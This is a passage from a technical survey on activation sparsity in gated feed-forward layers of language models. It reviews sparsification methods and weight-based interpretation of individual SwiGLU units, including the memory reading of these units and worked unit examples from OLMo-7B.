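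ReGLU keeps every unit with a positive gate input, so even before any retraining, the units that stay on aren't exactly the ones with large values. A unit with gate input g = 0.1 and up value u = 0.1 stays on, although its value is only 0.01, while a unit with a moderately negative gate input turns off even if a large up value made its SwiGLU value large. Switching to ReGLU also removes the resting outputs that RoShift found in many SwiGLU units, so the converted model has to replace them or learn to work without them.

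The stronger methods leave more room for the units' roles to change. The penalty in *ProSparse* cut the share of active units in Llama 2 7B from about 34% to 11%, turning off most of the units that a plain ReLU gate would have kept on for a typical token. dReLU removes negative values that are as large in magnitude as the positive ones it keeps, and 150 billion tokens of training probably changed which functions each unit performs.

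None of these papers compares individual units before and after conversion, although this would be fairly easy. Retraining starts from the original weights, so unit 500 in a converted layer developed from unit 500 in the original. One could run both models on the same text, count the active units in the converted model on each token, and select the same number of units with the largest absolute values in the original. If each set contained 10% of the layer and the choices were unrelated, the shared units would make up about 5% of the two sets combined. The comparison would also need a control, a SwiGLU model given the same further training, because extra training alone changes which units have large values.

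A more direct test would run the original model with only the units that the converted model activates on each token, then compare its perplexity with that of the original model using the same number of its own largest units. If the two were close, the conversion would have mostly exposed a selection of units that the original model already had. If perplexity were much higher with the converted model's units, retraining would have created a new selection.

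## Training gated layers to be sparse from the start

The units in a converted model were first trained with SiLU, so retraining has to adapt them to a gate that can close completely. Units trained with a sparse gate from the first step never come to depend on small negative gate outputs. Training from scratch also allows a fairer comparison of activation functions, because the models being compared can have the same training data and number of parameters.

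### Four activation functions under one recipe

*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of 1.3-billion-parameter models using ReLU, squared ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU, each trained on 100 billion tokens. ReLU did worst throughout. The other three ended close together, with ReGLU 0.2% behind SwiGLU on the evaluation tasks.

Counting exact zeros would have been useless for SwiGLU, so Zhang and colleagues counted a unit as active when its output, hᵢvᵢ, was longer than some threshold. Unlike a rule based on h alone, this takes the length of the value vector into account. They then measured the damage from dropping all the inactive units:

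error = ‖Σ hᵢvᵢ over dropped units‖ / ‖Σ hᵢvᵢ over all units‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dropped outputs that point in opposite directions cancel in the upper sum, so the error can be small even when many dropped units had sizeable outputs. In Llama 2 7B, dropping 70% of the units gave an error of about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 1%. The error predicted from an ideal Laplace distribution was larger, about 0.35 at the same 70%.

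In all four 1.3-billion-parameter models, accuracy was fairly stable up to an error of about 0.2 and then fell. Squared ReLU reached that error only when 95% of its units were dropped. At the same sparsity, ReLU and ReGLU had nearly twice the error, and SwiGLU did worse than any of the ReLU variants.

Some of squared ReLU's lead comes from the function itself. Suppose three units have inputs of 0.5, 1 and 4. The largest output makes up 73% of the total with ReLU and 93% with squared ReLU. Squaring shrinks small values relative to large ones, so more values fall below a threshold, but it creates no new zeros.

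A ReGLU unit with identical gate and up weights is exactly a squared-ReLU unit, and a SwiGLU unit with identical weights behaves almost like one. Squared ReLU performed about as well as the gated units in this comparison, which suggests that a model at this scale can get most of the benefit of multiplication without negative values or a second set of input weights.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to predict, before the layer ran, which of its units would be active. These predictors found the active units more reliably in the ReLU and squared-ReLU models than in the two gated ones. This may be because a gated unit's response depends on two dot products rather than the one that determines an ungated unit's response.

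Most active units changed from one token to the next, although neighbouring tokens shared well more than expected by chance. In squared-ReLU layers with about 2% of units active, roughly 5% of a token's active units had also been active on the previous token, compared with 2% expected by chance. In layers with about 7% active, the overlap was roughly 30%, compared with 7% by chance.

Squared ReLU has since appeared in larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted the exact zeros in Nemotron-H 8B, which has 24 feed-forward layers with 21,504 hidden units each. On average, 92.7% of the unit values were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. These zeros arose without a sparsity penalty. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, much as it did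 in the ReLU-based T5.

Even so, about 1,560 units per layer are active in Nemotron-H on a typical token, which is a long list to read. Their values all have the same sign, so Zhu and colleagues can save memory during training by storing every value without its sign bit and still recover the values exactly. Dropping the sign bit would corrupt the unit values of a ReGLU layer, which can be positive or negative.

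### A ReLU gate with a small penalty

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and Nvidia, kept the gated layer and made it much sparser. Their models use ReGLU. Like *ProSparse*, they add a penalty on the absolute unit values, but they apply it at a constant strength from the first step. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1 / LMN) · Σₗ Σₘ Σₙ |hₗₘₙ|

where L is the number of layers, M the number of tokens in a batch and N the number of hidden units in a layer. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the recommended value is 0.00002. Taken literally, this formula gives a remarkably weak penalty. If the average absolute unit value were 1, the penalty would add 0.00002 to a cross-entropy of about 2.3. It is hard to see how so small a term could close nearly all the gates, so the training code may well sum over units where the printed formula averages.

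The main experiments use a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers of 5,632 hidden units, trained on about 30 billion tokens of web text. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

| Gate and penalty | Active units per layer | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
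| ReLU, λ = 0.00002, inactive units revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| ReLU, λ raised gradually to 0.0003 | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Without a penalty, the ReLU gate left 911 units active, so about 84% of the unit values were zero. The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", which does not match its count. With the recommended penalty, only 29 units were active on average, or about one in 200. Custom GPU code let the penalized model process text about 18% faster than the unpenalized one.

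Cetin and colleagues call the decline in performance negligible. That is fair for accuracy, which fell by 0.2 points, but less so for the loss, which rose from 2.255 to 2.297. This rise corresponds to a perplexity about 4% higher, roughly the whole advantage of SwiGLU over ReLU in Shazeer's comparison. Perplexity was about 6% higher than in the SiLU model, mostly because of the penalty rather than the ReLU gate. Lomeli and colleagues found a wider gap in loss between SiLU and ReLU at the same model size, 0.039 instead of 0.015, so how much the ReLU gate raises the loss probably depends on the training recipe.

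The accuracy figures are also a fairly coarse measure. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer options, the models scored about 21%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. None of the seven tests requires the model to produce an obscure name or date, the kind of recall that declined most when GRIFFIN kept one set of units for a whole answer, so we can't tell from these tests whether a model with 29 active units per layer recalls fewer facts.

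Stronger penalties noticeably harm the model. According to the main text, there is essentially no loss of accuracy up to λ = 0.00003, but accuracy at that setting is 44.8% in an appendix table, about 1.5 points lower than without a penalty. At 0.0001, the highest value tried without increasing the penalty gradually, an average of less than one unit per layer was active per token.

Cetin and colleagues also trained models of other sizes with the recommended penalty. At every size from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the unpenalized model's. The average number of active units per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. All the models had 5,632 units per layer, but the larger ones had more layers, so the total number of active units per token rose from about 310 to 910.

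A person could read through a list of that length. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 6,900 units in each of its 32 layers, or about 220,000 in total, to stay within 1% of its original accuracy. That model is larger and much better trained, so part of the gap may reflect how much more information it stores, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than two hundredfold.

The few active units can still take positive or negative values, as in *ProSparse*. Cetin and colleagues don't report how often units take negative values, or whether individual units switch sign. Only a few memories are active in their layers, as in the older picture, but each memory isn't guaranteed to have a fixed effect on the ranking of tokens.

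Dropping the gate would give that guarantee, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy in these experiments. An ungated ReLU version with 8,192 units per layer and the same number of parameters scored 46.6% without a penalty and 46.5% with the recommended one, compared with 46.4% and 46.2% for the gated version. Cetin and colleagues caution that a difference might appear with longer training. Shazeer's results give some reason to expect one, since gated layers had a lower loss than ungated layers of equal size.

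### Dead units and busy tokens

A penalty that closes gates can close some of them permanently. Cetin and colleagues count a unit as dead during a training step if it is zero on all of the step's roughly one million tokens. With the recommended penalty, more than 30% of units were dead on average, a level reached within about the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps.

They tried two remedies. The first was to train for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then raise the penalty slowly from zero over the next 5,000. This kept nearly all the units from dying, but the number of active units rose slowly to 108 by the end of training, even though the final penalty was 15 times the recommended one. The second was to move the dead units' gate weights a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after every step, which eventually reopened the gates.

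This second method also removed nearly all dead units, and the average number of active units stayed at 29. Cross-entropy was 2.298, compared with 2.297, so making another third of the units available did not measurably improve prediction. If the layer is a memory, this model seems to have had more slots than it could use after 30 billion tokens.

A unit that responds to a rare fact, mentioned once in ten million tokens, would count as dead in most steps, although it might be the kind of dedicated slot that the memory picture predicts. The repair would damage this unit. Ten steps without a response would leave only about a third of its original gate weights, with random noise in place of the rest. The damage would barely change the average loss.

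The number of active units varies widely across layers and tokens. Cetin and colleagues ran about a million tokens through the model trained with the recommended penalty and found the fewest active units in the first two layers. The count then rose to a peak around layer 6 and declined. Without a penalty, the peak came around layer 13. Within a layer, the token with the most active units often had more than ten times the average.

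The tokens with the fewest active units tended to be parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", or the first halves of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The next token is easy to guess after these. Tokens with the most active units included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". The first few positions in a text also used many more units than later ones. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the model activates more units when a token carries a lot of information or when there is little context.

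This pattern is consistent with the layer acting as a memory, since there is more to look up about Vermont than about a token that is half of "doesn't". It fits less well with the idea that each fact has its own slot, because the most units respond together on the tokens most likely to call up specific knowledge. Counting active units can't show whether each one supplies a separate fact or they supply facts jointly.

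### Fixing the number of active units

A penalty lets the number of active units vary from token to token, while other designs fix that number in advance, at least approximately. *Spark Transformer* trains a gated layer from scratch with a target of 8% active units. It uses Google's Gemma 2 recipe and comes close to that model on standard benchmarks. The gate takes one part of the layer's input vector and the up branch takes the rest, so the layer can select its active units before computing their up values.

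Sorting thousands of gate inputs for every token is slow on AI chips, so the layer estimates a cutoff instead. If the gate inputs follow a normal distribution, about k of the N units will exceed

θ = mean + standard deviation · Q(1 − k/N)

where Q(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For 8% active units, Q(0.92) is about 1.41. Suppose the gate inputs on some token have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts the cutoff at about 1.8. The layer subtracts this from every gate input and sets negative results to zero. A gate input of 3 becomes 1.2, and one of 1.5 becomes 0. The layer then applies GELU and multiplies by the up value.

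Every gate that stays open therefore has a positive output, so the up value alone decides the sign of h, as in ReGLU. Unlike ReGLU's cutoff, this one changes with the token. The same gate input can leave a unit's gate open on one token and closed on another, depending on how strongly the other units respond, so whether a key matches depends partly on competition between units.

Google also uses activation sparsity in Gemma 3n, a released model that handles images as well as text. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page lists the sparsity as a new feature. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B* page specifies 95% sparsity for the first 10 of the 35 layers and none for the others. The smaller version also has 10 sparse layers, out of 30, according to the documentation's *Gemma3n E2B* page. The selection rule is probably close to the one in *Spark Transformer*, though these settings give only the target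 sparsity. At least two thirds of the layers in each version have no enforced sparsity, so reading the whole model as a sparse memory would still mean dealing with mostly dense layers.

Fixed budgets also work for models that started dense. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) takes trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and keeps their SwiGLU layers, including SiLU. For each token, the layer keeps the units with the largest absolute gate outputs and sets the others to zero. This is the CATS selection rule with a fixed number of units, but *SGA-Sparse* trains the whole model with the rule in place, for about 30 billion tokens.

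| Llama model | Original accuracy | 75% dropped | 85% dropped | Perplexity: original, 75%, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 9.7, 12.4, 12.6 |
| 3B | 62.6% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 7.8, 9.6, 9.7 |
| 8B | 67.7% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 6.2, 7.9, 8.1 |

Average accuracy on eight common-sense tests fell by at most 2.7 points, whereas applying the same rule without training lowered it by more than 16 points in every model at 85% sparsity. Perplexity on WikiText looks much worse, rising by 23% to 31%, but some of that rise may come from the switch to a new set of training texts. The new texts clearly had effects of their own, since the 1-billion-parameter model gained 7 points on ARC-Easy while losing most of its active units. The comparison doesn't include a dense model trained on the same texts, which would have separated the effect of the texts from the effect of sparsity.

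In unmodified models, the gate output is a poor guide to which units matter, and the up value is a better one. Yin and Li confirmed this in the 3-billion-parameter model, where selecting by up value rather than gate output raised accuracy by 9.8 points at 85% sparsity. When they then trained the model with each rule, selecting by gate output became more accurate after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion. At 75% sparsity, the two rules ended with equal accuracy.

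So the gate can learn to select units, as its name suggests. Yin and Li suspect that the up branch is a worse selector because its weights would have to both rank the units and set the size of their contributions, while SiLU already makes the gate suited to opening and closing. If we read the layer as a memory, this means training can bring the gate weights much closer to being keys, although we can't treat them as keys in an ordinary SwiGLU model. The selected units' activations can still be positive or negative.

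Yin and Li also compared their Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter model from Cetin and colleagues, limiting both to 15% of their units. The Llama model had a perplexity of 12.8 and an accuracy of 53.9%, against 15.4 and 50.3% for the other. Yin and Li describe the training budgets as matched at 20 billion tokens, but Cetin and colleagues' model was trained on only 20 billion tokens in total, while the Llama model had already gone through its original training. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of starting from a well-trained model, but is only weak evidence about the two ways of making a layer sparse.

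A better comparison starts from the same Llama models but replaces SiLU with ReLU, again keeping 15% of units and training on 20 billion tokens. SGA-Sparse scored 2.6 points higher than the ReLU version at 1 billion parameters and 1.0 point higher at 3 billion. Keeping SiLU seems to help somewhat in a model originally trained with it.

### Selecting linear units

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes furthest in separating the choice of units from what they contribute. In the layer that Schug proposes, called sgatlin, a small network gives every unit a score and selects the eight highest-scoring units in each of 16 parallel groups, or channels. The layer's output is

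Σ sᵢ (x · kᵢ) vᵢ

over the 128 selected units, where sᵢ is a unit's score, kᵢ its input weights and vᵢ its output vector. The unit value is the score multiplied by an ordinary dot product, with no activation function on either. Once the selection and the scores are fixed, the whole layer is linear in x.

Each channel has thousands of units, and scoring each one separately would take a lot of compute. The layer instead arranges the units in a square grid, scores each row and column, and gives each unit the sum of its row and column scores. A channel with 10,000 units then needs only 200 scores. As a side effect, units in the same row or column tend to be active together, because they have one of these two scores in common.

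Top scores will nearly always be positive, so the sign of x · kᵢ determines whether a unit adds or subtracts its value vector. This design distinguishes active from inactive units more clearly than any other gated layer discussed so far, but nothing in it favours one sign over the other for the active units.

Schug trained language models with this layer and with several alternatives, using the same amount of arithmetic for each. Replacing the usual dense layers with sgatlin lowered perplexity at four compute budgets. The sgatlin models had many more parameters, up to 4 billion, but in the largest ones each token used less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters. Schug notes that models trained with the same amount of arithmetic can still take different amounts of time to train on current chips.

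Schug tested models with 1.2 billion parameters at the largest budget and found that adding an activation function to the dot product made them worse.

| Function applied to x · kᵢ | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| SiLU (Swish) | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

Schug's explanation is that selecting the top units already makes the layer non-linear, so it needs no second source of non-linearity. This explains why the activation functions are unnecessary, but not why they do harm. Perhaps they remove negative contributions that the model needs. Perplexity improves from ReLU, which removes all negative values, to GELU, which lets through a little of the negative side, to SiLU, which lets through slightly more.

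The experiment can't quite establish this, because the functions also reduce the number of units that produce any output. If half the selected units have negative dot products, ReLU leaves about 64 of the 128 active. Selecting twice as many units in the ReLU version, or using the absolute value of the dot product, would help separate the loss of signs from the loss of units. By contrast, the small dReLU model of Yixin Song and colleagues did about as well as its SwiGLU counterpart without any negative unit values. It could easily use separate units to add and subtract the same vector, while a layer with eight places per channel has less room for this duplication.

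To see what the selected units do, Schug trained a much smaller four-layer model on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Between 97% and 99% of the units in each layer were active at least once over 128 stories, so this selection method seems to avoid the dead units that occur with a penalized ReLU gate. Schug then compared the units selected for different tokens. In the third layer, the units for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the units for "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and came from tokens with no obvious connection in meaning.

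Schug also tested whether the selection of units encodes facts. Schug collected pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, such as "turtle" and "slow", and gave the model prompts of the form "The turtle was". During the computation, Schug replaced the scores and selections with those from a prompt about a different noun, so the units selected for the other noun received the turtle's input vector.

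Let m be the model's score for the original adjective minus its score for the other noun's adjective. The effect of the replacement is

(m after replacement − m for the original prompt) / (m for the other prompt − m for the original prompt)

The effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as it does on the prompt with the other noun. For example, if m is 3 for the original prompt, −2 for the other one and 1 after the replacement, the effect is 0.4.

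Schug found moderate effects. Replacing the selections at the noun had a larger effect than replacing them at the last word of the prompt, which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it processes "turtle". The second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing the selections in all four layers had a much larger effect.

The choice of units therefore helps determine which fact the model recalls, as it must if the layer works as a memory with keys. But each replacement changed every selected unit in a layer at once, so a fact could be spread over all of them. The effects were also modest, so the model may partly recall facts in other ways. Schug suggests that such simple associations may be stored partly in the embeddings. The replacement left the turtle's own input vector in place, so that vector could also carry some of them.

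## What gated units read and write, judged from their weights

Schug's experiment could not show what any single unit contributes, but we can get a first answer from a unit's weights without running the model. We can use the angles between its gate weights, up weights and output vector to judge whether it strengthens what it reads, weakens it, or writes something else.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a tool for inspecting single gated units in this way. It grew out of their 2025 comparison of these angles in 12 models from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Computing the angles takes less than a minute per model and covers every unit, whereas most studies of single units examine a small sample.

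### Which signs carry information

Flipping the signs of both a SwiGLU unit's up weights and its output vector v leaves the layer's output unchanged. Flipping the signs of the gate weights can't be offset by another sign flip, because SiLU(2) is 1.76 while SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

We therefore can't interpret a positive unit value without knowing which way the output vector points. Flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector leaves the cosine between them unchanged, so the sign of that cosine is informative on its own. The same flip reverses the signs of the gate weights' cosines with the up weights and with the output vector, so neither sign is informative on its own, but whether the two signs match is.

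The two publications happen to report the same OLMo-7B unit with opposite signs. In 2025, its largest and smallest values were 5.12 and −3.48, and its output vector pointed away from the word "again". In *GLUScope*, its largest and smallest values are 3.48 and −5.12, and its output vector points towards "again". The two sign changes cancel, so both versions describe the same behaviour.

### Six classes of unit

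Gerstner and Schütze sort units by two of the three cosines, with a cutoff of 0.5. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives each class's share of the 352,256 units in OLMo-7B.

| Class | Cosine of up weights and output | Cosine of gate weights and output, ignoring sign | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
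| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

When its gate is open, an enrichment unit adds more of the direction its up weights detect, and a depletion unit removes some of that direction. In a conditional unit, the gate weights point in a different direction, so the change can depend on a separate condition. In a proportional-change unit, the output lies along the gate's direction, and the up value sets how much of that direction the unit adds or subtracts.

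A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so only a quarter of the output vector's squared length needs to lie along the direction the unit reads. The cutoff is still about 32 times the cosine typically found between two random directions in OLMo-7B's residual stream, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Its exact position is arbitrary, and one closely examined unit counts as conditional because its cosine is 0.4992.

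In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of units belong to one of the first five classes, meaning that they write along or against a direction they read. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these units are conditional enrichment units. The same class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, though the layer where it becomes common varies somewhat. In Yi, it includes 68% of the units in the first layer, almost none in the next layers, and about 25% per layer around layers 11 to 17 of 32.

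In later layers, by contrast, the median cosine between a unit's up weights and its output vector falls below zero, so more than half of the units have output vectors that point at least slightly against the direction their up weights detect. Conditional depletion units also appear in the later-middle layers of some models, making up 17% of layer 9 in the 16-layer OLMo-1B.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early units enrich a concept with related ones, as a first step in recalling facts, and that the late units remove attributes the model doesn't need for the next token. Some units fit the first idea well. For example, one unit in layer 4 of OLMo-7B is strongly active on "Ireland", and the words linked to its weights include "Irish", "Dublin", "UK" and "London". Gerstner and Schütze did not test either idea by removing the units.

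These results complicate the view of gated units as key-value memories, even without considering signs. A lookup table returns something other than its key, while an enrichment unit partly returns a stronger version of the key itself. The cosines are usually well below 1, though, so the output vector can also contain new content. Orthogonal output, the largest class in OLMo-7B, has the weights that most resemble a key paired with a different value.

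### The contrast with ungated models

Models with the older, ungated design show a different pattern. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found units that write against what they read mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained ungated GELU models with 29 million to 405 million parameters and found such opposition almost everywhere. In the largest model, 83% of units had an output vector pointing against the direction that activates them. Among the 16 most strongly coupled units in each layer, the share was 98.5%, up from half at initialization.

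Oh and colleagues also tested whether training creates this pairing. They kept a layer's input directions and output vectors but shuffled which belonged together, 999 times. They then measured how symmetric the layer's response to small changes in its input is, which depends on the pairing. Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffled versions, while untrained models fell within the shuffled range.

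In both gated and ungated models, the direction a unit writes in is closely tied to the direction it reads from. Most ungated units oppose their input, but many gated units seem to reinforce it. Part of this difference disappears once we consider what a gated unit does when its gate is closed.

### Double checking, and the other three quadrants

In most gated units, the gate weights and up weights are close to perpendicular, but they can still respond to the same concept. For example, if the gate weights are (1, 0), the up weights are (0, 1) and a concept lies along (1, 1), the two weight vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

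If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the unit would be strongly positive for inputs anywhere to the right of the vertical axis. With perpendicular weights, it is strongly positive only in the upper-right quadrant, where g and u are both positive, so its key is more precise.

This describes only one quadrant, but the unit also has output in the other three. Suppose the output vector is (0, 1), the same as the up weights, a pure case of conditional enrichment. The table follows four inputs through the unit. The last column shows the coordinate along the up weights before and after adding the unit's output.

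| g | u | Unit value h | Coordinate along the up weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | 2 becomes 5.52 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | −2 becomes −5.52 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | 2 becomes 1.52 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.48 | −2 becomes −1.52 |

In the second row, the gate weights match the input and the up weights point away from it, so the unit subtracts its output vector as strongly as it adds it in the first row. This could not happen with parallel weights, because h would never be negative. Perpendicular weights narrow the region in which the unit adds its output vector, but they create an equally large region in which it subtracts that vector. Only a second ReLU, as in dReLU, would limit the unit's activity to the upper-right quadrant.

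In the last two rows, the gate is closed, and the effect reverses and is much smaller. The unit pulls the coordinate towards zero whatever its sign, so a unit classed as enrichment weakens what it reads.

In most units, the gate and up weights are not exactly perpendicular. If the angle between them is θ degrees and inputs are equally likely in every direction, g and u are both positive on (180 − θ)/360 of inputs, and g is positive while u is negative on θ/360. At 90 degrees, both shares are 25%. One conditional enrichment unit in OLMo-7B, which promotes "well", has an angle of about 62 degrees, so its shares are about 33% and 17%.

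Its measured values are more lopsided than that. Across 20 million tokens of training text, the largest was 18.63, on "Oh" just before ", well", and the most negative was −3.66. An input that contains the concept raises both g and u, so the strongest responses occur when both are positive.

### Closed gates in whole models

The reversal in the last two rows matters because gates are usually closed. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured ten gated models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, and found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a given token. In the early and middle layers they studied, 53% to 91% of units have an output vector that points at least slightly in the direction of their up weights. When its gate is closed, each of these units, which they call strengthening, writes back a small negative multiple of what its up weights detect.

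Each such contribution is tiny, but a layer has thousands of them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how far a layer's feed-forward output counteracts what the previous layer wrote. Strengthening units with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of this effect. The figure can exceed 100% because strengthening units with open gates have the opposite effect.

The two kinds of model therefore seem to conflict partly because the studies used different methods. Gerstner and Schütze compare only the weights, which describes a unit when its gate is open. Oh and colleagues also include the activation function, averaged over real inputs, and by that measure some of the strongest units in the middle layers are opposed even in the gated OLMo-1B. A "conditional enrichment" unit may enrich on a minority of tokens and slightly deplete on the rest.

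Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between how often a unit's gate is open and the cosine similarity of its up-projection and output weights. Units that reinforce what they read tend to open rarely, and less often than units that oppose it.

### A unit that promotes "when"

Unit 30.10972 of OLMo-7B is in layer 30, the second-to-last layer (counting from zero), and belongs to the proportional-change class. Its output vector points away from the model's output-token vector for "when". The gate weights point in roughly the same direction as the output vector, with a cosine of 0.58, so the gate opens when "when" is not already a candidate for the next word. The up weights point toward "when" and away from words such as "timing" and "dates".

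If "when" is absent and the text suggests something about time, g is positive and u is negative, so the unit value is negative. The unit's output vector points away from "when", so multiplying it by a negative value makes "when" more likely. If neither "when" nor time-related words are present, u is positive, and the unit makes "when" even less likely.

The most negative value in the sample, −6.14, came on the final "at" of "puts you on multiple webpages at", which was followed by "as soon as". Many other strongly negative values also fell on "at" where the text should have read "at once". Gerstner and Schütze found what looks like the same text elsewhere with "at when" instead. They suspect that software paraphrased an original by replacing "once" with its synonyms, and that the result was in the model's training data. If so, the unit's strongest responses reflect a quirk of machine-paraphrased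 web text, the kind of odd, specific fact one might expect a memory slot to hold.

The largest positive value was 2.67, after a sentence about enjoying the rest of the new year. The next word there was "You".

This unit promotes its word through negative values, but the sign is only a convention. If we flip the signs of its up weights and output vector, the output points towards "when", the up weights point towards "timing" and "dates", and the extremes become 6.14 and −2.67. The unit then looks like an ordinary memory whose key is "time-related, and 'when' not yet present". With either choice of sign, it raises "when" on some tokens and lowers it on others.

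If "when" is already a strong candidate, the gate is closed, with g negative and SiLU(g) slightly below zero, so both of the unit's effects reverse and shrink. For example, the unit lowers "when" a little if time-related words are present.

### A unit that needs SiLU's negative range

Unit 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, is the one whose signs differ between the two publications. In the *GLUScope* version, its output vector points towards "again", while its gate weights and up weights both point away from it. The cosine between its up weights and output vector is −0.85, which makes it a depletion unit.

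| Gate input g | Up value u | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it (h down to −5.12) | next word often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| positive | positive | 15% with the row below | raises it (h up to 3.48) | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | 15% with the row above | lowers it slightly | no clear pattern |
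| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it (h up to 1.58) | "again" is correct or plausible |

The first row shows the unit's usual state. The gate weights indicate that "again" is absent, the up weights indicate that it is present, and the unit lowers "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this prevents "again" from competing with similar adverbs that fit better.

In the second row, the unit adds "again" where the word is irrelevant, such as after "door" when the next word is "often". Their explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so unrelated content sometimes happens to point away from "again". By adding "again", the unit would cancel this accidental negative component.

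The last row is the most interesting because a ReLU gate would output zero there. A typical example is the token "once", which is often followed by "again". Earlier layers have already made "again" somewhat likely, so g and u are both negative, which makes the unit value positive. The unit therefore adds to "again", although it is classed as removing what it reads.

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the measured maximum of 1.58 requires an up value with a magnitude of at least roughly 5.7. Such a response needs a strong signal from the up branch while the gate is nearly, but not completely, closed.

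A search for the unit's largest values would return those near −5 and 3.5 and miss the readable cases, which are at 1.58 or less. The *GLUScope* tool avoids this problem by keeping the 16 strongest texts separately for each of the four sign combinations. Geva and colleagues could rely on a single list of top prefixes because a ReLU unit has only one kind of active state.

The weights were also a poor guide to how often each state occurs. The gate and up weights are about 44 degrees apart, so if inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the gate would be open and the up value negative on about 12% of tokens. The measured share was 67.7%. The inputs to this layer evidently have a strong common component, which can't be detected from the angles between weights.

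### A slot that can add or subtract

One could try to keep the memory picture by treating each gated unit as two slots, one containing v and the other −v, each with its own key. This works for some units, such as 30.5372, where both directions correspond to recognisable answers. Its output vector has "natural" at one end and tokens beginning with "inst" at the other. On "Massachusetts", the unit promotes "Institute", as in Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

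Only one end of the "again" unit's output vector has a clear meaning. Subtracting the vector makes "again" less likely but doesn't promote any other particular word. The unit is better described as making one word more or less likely, depending on the context, than as storing two answers. This resembles the veto that Geva and colleagues suspected in their ReLU model, except that here a single unit can both promote a word and veto it.

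*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* distinguishes prediction units, which raise the scores of a small set of tokens, from suppression units, which lower the scores of such a set. In a gated model, the output vector alone doesn't determine a unit's type, because the unit's value can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze therefore guess the value's usual sign from the cosine between the gate and up weights. This rule labels unit 31.9634 a prediction unit, but the unit lowers the score of "again" on more than two thirds of tokens.

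Some gated units come close to having activations of only one sign. Gerstner and Schütze studied one unit from each of their six classes, and in four of them the largest positive activation was five to six times the size of the largest negative one. For these four units, the value vector shows most of what a strong response does. The ratio was lower for the other two, at 2.3 for the "when" unit and 1.5 for the "again" unit. These ratios compare only extremes, so they are weak evidence about ordinary tokens. A unit could rarely have large positive activations and have small negative ones most of the time.

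### How far six units can be trusted

The six units are the best-understood examples, but they are unusual in several ways. Gerstner and Schütze chose them from the prediction and suppression units, which make up about 0.5% of OLMo-7B, and mostly took the clearest one in each class. All six are in the last four of 32 layers, so their output goes through little further processing before it affects the next word. In five of the six, the gate and up weights have a cosine of at least 0.45 in absolute value, which produces double checking. In most units, this cosine is near zero.

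Gerstner and Schütze also list several dozen other units, many of which they noticed because of strong activation on a particular name. They interpret these units more quickly, and some of the interpretations fail. One unit is active on "Paris" and makes the word "score" less likely, and they write that they have no idea what is happening. Another responds to words about authorities and uncertainty but is active on "Philippines", and they could not identify why.

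The angle between two weight vectors is an imperfect measure of how similar their meanings are, even when the weights are easy to interpret. In unit 25.8607, the gate and up weights are not very similar as vectors, but the tokens closest to each are related to cities. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that the two branches respond to different things, and the "conditional" classes probably include many units whose branches both respond to the same concept.

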